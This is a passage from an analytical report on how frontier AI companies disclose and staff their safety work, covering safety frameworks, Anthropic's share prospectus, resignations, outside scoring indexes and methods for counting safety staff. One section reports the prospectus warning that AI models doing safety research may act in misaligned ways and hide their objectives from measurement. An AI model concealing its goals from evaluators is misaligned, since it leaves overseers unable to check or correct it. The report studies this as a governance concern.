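None of these powers lets its holder stop a release. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. Where the risk is acceptable, it writes only that the model "may be approved" for continued development, without saying by whom. In a section of about 130 words on responsibility for managing risk, OpenAI writes that it maintains governance structures "designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws". The law requires the company to describe those structures, and this phrase does little more than restate the requirement.

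OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of its older Preparedness Framework for more detail on who decides. The Preparedness Framework is more informative on this subject than the newer document because it makes clear that the chief executive has the final say. It is uncertain whether OpenAI could be fined for departing from the appendix. A lawyer could argue that the reference makes the appendix part of the framework that California enforces, or that it only points readers to background.

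Nearly all the numbers in OpenAI's framework are deadlines and thresholds. OpenAI will assess the framework at least every 12 months, consider updating the reports on its most capable models every six months, and publish important changes within 30 days. It promises incident response "27/7/365", presumably meaning 24 hours a day. The framework gives no headcount, budget or amount of computing power for safety work.

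METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary company and based mainly on the EU Code, has separate headings for defining responsibilities, allocating appropriate resources and promoting a healthy risk culture. Of these three topics, OpenAI's public document has a section only on responsibilities, though the full version for the AI Office may well cover the other two.

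OpenAI's list of officers dates from May, before Johannes Heidecke stopped leading safety systems and Dylan Scandinaro left the post of head of Preparedness. Replacing an officer is hardly a material change to a framework, but abolishing the Preparedness post might be, because the framework gives whoever holds it the right to propose changes. If OpenAI has abolished the post, the 30-day rule could require a public explanation, though the company could reply that a right to make suggestions is too minor to make the change material.

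Microsoft gave its own document the same title. In the first version, from February 2025, staff who have tested a model send a recommendation to the executives or delegates who make the final decision. Microsoft also says that internal auditors and the board provide oversight and that employees can report concerns anonymously. This describes the decision process in more detail than OpenAI's newer framework does on its own, but a delegate could be almost anyone in a company of Microsoft's size, and the document gives no staff numbers either.

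Neither company was more open about its staff in these frameworks than in its voluntary statements. Microsoft's most useful staff count came from a voluntary report. The frameworks do have one practical advantage, which is that someone other than a journalist can demand to know whether the company followed its framework.

### Anthropic's share prospectus

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. A company must give this document to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic amended the filing in early November, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

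The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is unusually long. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it takes up 93 of the 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts it at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of the risk section in Meta's filing. The length of such a section mostly reflects how much a company and its lawyers want to warn investors, and gives little indication of how many people are working to reduce the risks.

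Securities rules require a company to describe its workforce if this is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The description must include the number of employees and any workforce measures that managers focus on in running the business, where these are material. Anthropic reported about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes. The outlet gives no separate figure for safety staff. An investor could argue that such a figure is material for a company that markets itself on safety. Anthropic could answer that investors need to know whether its models are safe, and that they can't judge this from a headcount.

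The totals are still useful. Critics of Microsoft had to compare its responsible AI staff with an outside estimate of its AI workforce, and OpenAI never published the total behind its promise of 20 per cent of its computing power. Anthropic has now published both kinds of total under threat of a lawsuit. For example, a safety team making up a tenth of the company would have had 94 people in 2024 and would need 530 now. The company spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so a pledge of a fifth of that spending would have come to about $1.8 billion.

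Some of Anthropic's disclosures make safety headcounts harder to interpret than they used to be. In Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company warns that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". Misaligned behaviour by those models could undermine the work, and Anthropic expects that its ability to measure alignment "may decline" as models get better at hiding their objectives. A safety team of 100 people with capable AI assistants may get more done than 300 people without them, but if the assistants are the source of a problem, the smaller team may miss it where the larger one would have caught it.

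Anthropic also names dependence on people as a risk. Ortutay counts a possible failure to retain key staff among the filing's more mundane warnings, and Nolan lists the reputation of chief executive Dario Amodei among the risks that stood out.

### How liability shapes the wording

Under American law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contained a materially false statement. The company is liable even if the mistake was honest. Directors and banks can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, so lawyers usually want a document that supports each figure. A company would need a definition of safety work and a list of names to print "more than 400 people work on safety".

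EconoTimes lists a planned sale of 825 million Anthropic shares. If a false statement caused the price to fall $1 below what the buyers had paid, their claims could reach $825 million.

A company is liable for leaving out a fact only if a rule required it or if the omission makes something else in the document misleading. General statements are also fairly safe, because courts often find them too vague for an investor to have relied on. In the passages Ortutay quotes, for example, Anthropic writes that "frontier AI companies must invest in safety and alignment". The sentence is about AI companies in general, gives no amount, and would be nearly impossible to prove false.

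Warnings are legally safer for companies than promises, but some American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as something that might happen when it already has. A warning that key staff may leave could be misleading if the head of a central team had already resigned. This reasoning would be hard to apply if only one or two researchers had left a company of 5,300 people.

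Readers disagreed about how frank the filing was. Nolan called the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company planning to go public, and quoted Anthropic's admission that concern about existential risk exists even "within our organization". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought it was too mild. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complained that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The two were using different comparisons. Any mention of human extinction is startling compared with an ordinary prospectus, but a passing mention is restrained compared with Amodei's own estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that AI destroys humanity.

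If Mowshowitz is right about the costs, liability may be pushing a company to understate its safety effort. Safety spending reduces what investors receive, and a company that promised to keep spending could be sued if it later stopped. Anthropic has some protection because, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. It could defend a large safety budget on that ground, although the duty doesn't specify how much it should spend.

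According to the filing, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, chooses a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Other employees receive a special class of stock that lets them vote on "certain limited matters", and Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Safety researchers therefore have a small formal say in the company's governance as employees, which they share with the sales staff, who may soon outnumber them if they don't already.

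### The resignations of Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon

Two researchers left Anthropic with public warnings in the months before the filing. Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 and published an open letter. It described in general terms how hard it had been to let values govern actions throughout Sharma's time at the company, but did not accuse Anthropic of cutting safety staff or overruling a particular decision.

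Jacob Coxon's resignation in September was more public. By 9 September, Deutscher (2026) was already describing a wide debate in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters who wanted a ban on using AI to build ever more powerful AI without human direction. The timing is awkward for the company because Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as making that kind of self-improvement the core of its business plan.

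Anthropic had pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy when Coxon resigned. In November a spokesperson gave a broader reply in Nolan (2026), *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, saying that the company remained "true to our vision" of putting safety and humans at the centre and had tried to make safety something that companies compete on. Neither reply included a number or could settle whether the company had become less careful.

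Three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. The prospectus makes this plausible. At most 940 of the 5,300 employees in September 2026 could have been there at the end of 2024, so more than four in five had joined in 21 months. Most of the earliest employees came from the AI safety community, and it would be surprising if most of the thousands who followed did too. But a company's safety culture can weaken even while it hires more safety researchers. If Anthropic published its safety headcount for 2024 and 2026, readers could tell whether both had happened.

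Departures like these could also affect future hiring. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety standards for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Adler's acquaintances may not be typical, but if the view spreads among the people Anthropic wants to hire, the warning about retaining key staff will apply to the safety teams more than to most others.

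### What would count as a safety team under the White House Accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters reported in December that they are supposed to have internal safety teams and outside auditors in place by 31 December 2026, a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

Most of the six already have people who could qualify. OpenAI could name the safety organisation that Saachi Jain leads, and Anthropic could name its Safeguards team. If existing teams count, a company could meet the deadline by designating one in a memo. If the team has to be new, a company could move 20 people into it from an old team without changing its total safety staff.

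A reasonable minimum would start with a team of people whose main job is model safety, under a named leader. An executive committee that meets monthly can make decisions but can't run tests. The team would also need access to models before the company uses them internally, since several of the risks in OpenAI's framework arise before customers see the model. It should be able to report to the board, or to an executive who doesn't also run the launch. Anyone who overrules the team's objection to a release should have to do so in writing.

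By this standard, a team of 15 could count, while a network of 400 part-time advisers might not. Size still matters, because a team of three could meet every condition but be too busy to test anything properly. A company could address this by stating how many models the team is responsible for and how many full-time equivalents it has.

The outside auditor could check most of this in a few days using a staff list, the team's written remit and records of the team's last few objections. The public would learn only the answers that the company lets the auditor publish.

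## How outsiders have checked the claims

Researchers outside the companies have had to check these claims without staff lists, which could let an auditor settle many of them in a few days. They have scored the companies' documents, sent out questionnaires, estimated staff numbers from public information and interviewed people who do safety work.

### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the eight commitments of 2023. It used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, which joined a year after the first signatories, lowest, at 13 per cent.

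One indicator is whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams. The White House never explained what that meant, so the researchers wrote their own test. A company had to identify such a team, and its documents had to show that the team had adequate resources, authority to address risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection passed. Both had built trust and safety assessments into their pre-launch process and let their teams use a full range of tools to block malicious users.

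Adobe failed because it described an AI ethics engineering team and some of its actions, but not its power. Amazon wrote about training employees in fairness and privacy, and Anthropic wrote that speeding up safety work was a company-wide goal. Any of these companies may have had a powerful team, since a zero only means the scorers found no published evidence of one. Microsoft also got a zero, although it had reported over 400 responsible AI staff in its 2024 report. A headcount alone may not have been enough, or the scorers may not have considered responsible AI staff a trust and safety team.

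The two passes are awkward because Google had split up its central review team in January 2024 and Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff that March, nine months before the cut-off for evidence. The reasons for Inflection's pass closely match the policy it wrote for the Bletchley summit in October 2023. If the pass was based on that policy, Inflection got credit for a team that had probably lost most of its members. Google's pass is easier to defend because a compulsory check before launch can continue with different people carrying it out.

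Two of the researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6 per cent. The whole group discussed the rest. Wang and colleagues call that rate substantial agreement, but two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so the rate is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements to vague wording in the commitments, and their clearest example is the promise to empower trust and safety teams.

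The paper also gives inconsistent average scores for protecting model weights, 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which gets zero in the text and full marks in the detailed results. The error doesn't affect the staffing indicator.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June, and seven outside experts assigned the grades. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

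The institute drew on news reports as well as company documents, unlike Wang and colleagues or the Leverhulme group that scored the Bletchley submissions. It also surveyed the companies, asking a more precise question about staffing than any government had. It requested the approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and engineers on teams that mainly do technical safety research. It asked companies to count each person once, in their primary team, and to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research. Full answers would have made the companies' staff numbers roughly comparable for the first time.

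The July and December 2025 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* included the same question. The table shows the answers.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No survey answers | Names teams, no number | Names teams, no number |
| Google DeepMind | No survey answers | Apparently blank | Apparently blank |
| Meta | No survey answers | No survey answers | Names teams, no number |
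| OpenAI | "Multiple teams", no number | Lists seven subteams and projects, no number | Lists eight, no number |
| xAI | Four | Apparently blank | No survey answers |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Confidential | 20 to 30 | "10+" |

Only xAI and Z.ai gave a number. Z.ai's December and July answers cover different groups, so the apparent halving of its safety staff may not be real. In December the company counted its evaluation, safety and post-training teams together. (Post-training turns a raw model into a usable assistant, and much of it has little to do with safety.) In July it counted only its Safety Center, which works on immediate product safety. Its answer of "10+" also has no upper limit.

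OpenAI's 2026 answer quickly went out of date. It named Johannes Heidecke as a leader of the safety teams and listed Preparedness first among the subteams. The institute published the answer in July. Heidecke left that same month, and OpenAI divided up the Preparedness work at the end of it.

Companies lose little by withholding the size of their safety staff, because none of the 37 indicators measures it. The three companies with the highest grades all withheld it. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published safety framework, but reviewers raised their grades in that area slightly because they had dedicated safety teams. Alibaba Cloud didn't return the survey.

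The reviewers paid more attention to authority. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of its executives. They noted that OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, and that Meta's framework gives the board no power over releases. At xAI they found no defined decision-maker and no advisory or oversight body. Like the Leverhulme scores, these findings cover only what the companies have written down.

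The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify the companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. That assumption is uncomfortable because the Index also concludes that public commitments are an unreliable guide to practice at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. The grades also involve a lot of judgement. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and not all of them graded every area. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, which measures the company's policy views more than its openness.

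### Counting staff from public traces

Since the companies rarely give numbers, some outsiders have made their own estimates. Olson counted about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned summary of her column. That was 3.4 per cent of more than 11,000 employees. Mentat notes that neither the counting method nor the definition of a safety job is public.

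In the summary, OpenAI accounts for roughly 200 of the total and xAI for two or three, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. The OpenAI figure matches the one Zico Kolter gave in court two months after the column. Olson was therefore probably counting most kinds of safety staff, not only the long-term researchers in Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the number of technical AI safety researchers at 604 full-time equivalents across companies, universities and nonprofits, including 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Kolter's figure for OpenAI is 13 times as large, which seems to be mostly because he defines safety more broadly.

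The smaller figures are also rough, because they rest partly on each organisation's published research and leave out people who divide their time between safety and other work. In the discussion of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a reader objected that the analysis included Google DeepMind but not other frontier companies, and the author promised to add more. The author also admitted to guessing what fraction of the staff at non-technical organisations worked on AI safety.

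A more careful count could start from professional profiles, such as those on LinkedIn. The researcher collects everyone who lists the company as their current employer, searches their job titles and descriptions for words such as "safety" and "alignment", then checks the results by hand. An invented company with 200 safety staff shows how this can go wrong:

| Step | People |
|---|---|
| True safety staff | 200 |
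| Have a public profile that names the company | 150 |
| Mention safety work in that profile | 90 |
| Wrongly included: left the company without updating their profile | 15 |
| Wrongly included: work on the safety of buildings or data centres | 15 |
| Final count | 120 |

The count of 120 is 40 per cent too low, and a reader could not tell this from the figure alone. Sixty of the missing people have profiles but use a title such as "member of technical staff", which is common at AI companies. Shared duties cause overcounting, because an engineer who spends one day a week on safety may mention it prominently.

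Author lists on research papers can help show how many people the profiles missed. Suppose the same company's safety papers have 60 authors on its staff, and 36 of them are among the 90 people correctly found through profiles. The profiles then included 60 per cent of the authors. If they included the same share of all safety staff, the total would be 90 ÷ 0.6, or 150. That is closer to 200 but still too low, because people who publish are more likely to keep a detailed profile. Reviewers and investigators, who seldom publish, would be the most undercounted.

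Counting publications instead of people brings other problems. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and had an AI model judge from the titles whether each was about safety. Finke found that the share of safety work rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic.

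The Anthropic result may be wrong. A commenter noticed that the analysis had missed many of the company's safety posts, which appear only on a separate alignment blog, and Finke accepted that the analysis needed a new version. Another commenter raised the deeper problem that companies publish very little of the research that makes their main models more capable. Suppose a company runs 100 projects, with 10 on safety, 10 on other sciences and 80 on making its models more capable. If it publishes only the safety and other science projects, safety makes up half of its published research but a tenth of all its research.

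Job advertisements show what a company plans to do next. Epoch AI, a research group, used them to study AI companies' priorities and found seven robotics roles at OpenAI and nine at Google DeepMind. The same method could measure the share of vacancies that are in safety. But one advertisement may fill ten posts or none, and a high share could be a bad sign, because a safety team that keeps losing people will advertise more than a stable one.

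### What interviews found about influence

None of these counts shows whether anybody listens to the safety staff. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Smart and colleagues (2023) studied technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. Three of the four researchers were at Stanford and one was at Google Research. They found little connection between the companies' policies, daily practice and results, and identified three barriers that help explain why.

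The first barrier to ethics work was the product launch, which everything else in the company had to fit around. The second was measurement, because companies reward employees for meeting numerical goals and ethics work is hard to put into numbers. Someone who prevents a harmful feature has no equivalent to an engineer's count of new users. The third was frequent reorganisation, which cut the workers off from the knowledge and relationships they relied on. Someone who has spent a year earning a product manager's trust has to start again when either of them moves.

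According to Ali and colleagues, raising a concern carried a personal risk, particularly for people from marginalised backgrounds. Interviews are a good way to uncover this kind of risk, but they can't show how common it is, since people with bad experiences may be more willing to talk and people who fear for their jobs may be less willing.

The study also predates most frontier safety frameworks, so some of its findings may fit today's safety staff less well. Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack produces numbers, and a company can set in its framework, in advance, which results require action. That could remove much of the measurement barrier. But reviewers for the 2026 Index found that few frameworks have numerical thresholds, so staff often still have to argue about what a result means.

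Employees who speak up also still seem to face personal risk. Of the nine companies in the Index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. The reviewers judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud had handled complaints in ways inconsistent with their policies. Not all of the incidents concerned AI safety (the one at Alibaba followed a report of sexual assault), but an employee deciding whether to object to a launch would probably still consider them.

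### Is safety work better inside product teams?

Microsoft, Google and Meta each defended breaking up or moving a central team by saying the work would continue, usually closer to the people building the products.

There is a good case for this, mainly that problems are easier to fix early. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside safety tests finished only after the model was in broad use within the company. An internal team can have the same problem if it waits for others to bring it their work. A specialist in the product team can attend the design meetings, which a central team rarely has time to do. Google's central team had about 30 people for more than 500 reviews a year. The scoring by Wang and colleagues also gives the companies some support, because Google passed the staffing test by making safety assessments part of the ordinary process before a launch.

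The case against moving specialists into product teams is that all three barriers in the interview study are likely to get worse there. The specialist's manager is now responsible for the launch date and, at the end of the year, compares the specialist's work with that of engineers who have measurable results. The move is itself a reorganisation, so it breaks up working relationships even if the new structure is better. The specialist may also have to object alone, where a central team could have objected together under its own director. A Microsoft employee also objected that nobody is left to look at the products as a whole.

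These arguments are mostly about different tasks. Specialists in product teams are probably better at finding and fixing problems early, while a central team is probably better at refusing a launch. A company could have both by placing most of its specialists in product teams and keeping a small central group that decides their pay and promotions and can hold a release. The companies' defence is much more convincing when they keep such a group. Google and Meta did not describe one when they moved their teams. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI but has not shown how often the office delays a product.

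Meta has not published some of the data that would settle the argument, such as how much time its transferred staff still spend on safety. Outsiders would also need to know who decides the pay and promotion of these staff, how many of their objections change or delay a launch, and what share of serious problems the company discovers only after release.

That share needs a comparison, because changes in the products can also affect it. Suppose a company moves its specialists into one product group in January and into a second in July. In the previous year, each group found 20 per cent of its serious problems after release. If the first group's share rises to 30 per cent by June and the second's stays at 20, the move probably did harm. If both rise to 30 per cent, the more likely cause is something that affected the whole company, such as harder products or faster launches. If the first group's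 share falls to 10 per cent while the second's stays at 20, the company has good evidence for its defence.

The comparison would work only if both groups looked equally hard for problems after release, since a group that stops looking will appear to improve. An outside tester could check this by examining a sample of products from each group. Companies that already record safety problems after release, as Microsoft does, would also need to record when reviewers first saw each product and whether they had raised the problem before launch.
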